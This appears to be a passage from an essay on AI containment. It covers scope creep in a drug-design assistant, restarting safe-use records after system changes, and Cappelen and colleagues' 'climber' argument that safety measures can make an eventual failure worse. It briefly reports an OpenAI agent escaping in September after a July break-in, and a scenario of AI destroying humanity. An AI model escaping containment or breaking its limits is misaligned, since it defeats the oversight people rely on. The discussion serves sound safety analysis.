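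A drug-design assistant's scope would probably grow through a series of sensible decisions. At first it only returns lists of molecules. A few months later it can search new papers, because chemists are tired of pasting them in. Then it gets access to the stockroom database, so that it stops proposing experiments with missing ingredients, and permission to write small programs for a new instrument. Each addition may pass its own safety test, but the additions can interact. The number of possible pairs grows from three with three tools to 45 with ten, and testing the newest tool alone covers none of them.

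The assistant's good record would encourage this growth. *AI Survival Stories* argues that AI safety is unstable because developers respond to it by making their systems more powerful. They are repeatedly tempted to give up a little control because doing so may gain them a lot of capability. Turchin similarly warns that a good containment system may encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments. Success also leads to more use. If ten laboratories adopt the assistant, together they reach 1,000 uses in a tenth of the time one would need.

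A record of safe use loses much of its value when the system changes. A thousand safe uses without internet access are weak evidence about the risk with access, so operators should restart the count after any change that could affect containment. A company that updates its assistant every week might never collect enough experience with one version to judge its safety with much confidence. Keeping the domain fixed would help, since the company could at least rule out new tools and tasks as a source of new risk.

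### Whether delaying a failure makes it worse

If an AI system is certain to fail eventually and becomes more powerful in the meantime, postponing the failure could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

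Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting an event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

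It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, one period in which it falls behind may be enough for disaster.

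The argument depends heavily on failure being certain, however. Suppose that the harm an AI could do doubles every year, and that a safeguard delays its failure from year two to year five. The failure is then eight times as harmful. If it is still certain to happen, the safeguard has made things worse. But if the safeguard also gives people a better than seven in eight chance of avoiding failure altogether, the expected harm falls. That standard is demanding but well short of perfection, and any benefits from the extra three years would lower it.

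Readers who discussed Cappelen and colleagues' paper online objected that it assumes its conclusion and overlooks a pause in AI development, the main measure many safety advocates want. A pause would stop the climb, so the third premise would not apply. The paper leaves room for this reply, since it lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the possible implications of its argument.

A fixed domain restriction might avoid the third premise for the same reason. If a theorem prover never gains new skills or connections, a failure in its tenth year need not be worse than one in its first. But if its owners give it internet access and a budget because it has been safe for ten years, the restriction, like the climber's chalk, has led to a situation where a failure could do more harm.

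Another reply is to accept that failures will happen and limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against a very powerful AI, because the people and devices that limit damage are fallible too, and some damage is irreversible. They concede that a measure can both prevent failure and reduce the damage when it happens, like handles on the rock face that the climber could grab as she falls. Similarly, an assistant without a purchasing account can do less harm even if it breaks its other limits.

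People may also learn from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to every later climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up. OpenAI's experience partly supports the optimists. It expanded its monitoring after the July break-in. The improved safeguards did not prevent another agent from escaping in September, but an alarm went off within 15 minutes. The July break-in did limited damage, so learning does not always require a disaster.

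*AI Survival Stories* gives a hypothetical example of how a successful safeguard could prevent people from learning. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI that could have destroyed a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper therefore proposes "accident leveraging", or using accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. In a later response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that they do not support causing accidents or allowing them to happen.

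*AI Survival Stories* also suggests that a near-accident might be enough to cause a ban. In its 2030 scenario, the safety technology could save the city and still provide the warning, as long as people found out how close the AI had come.
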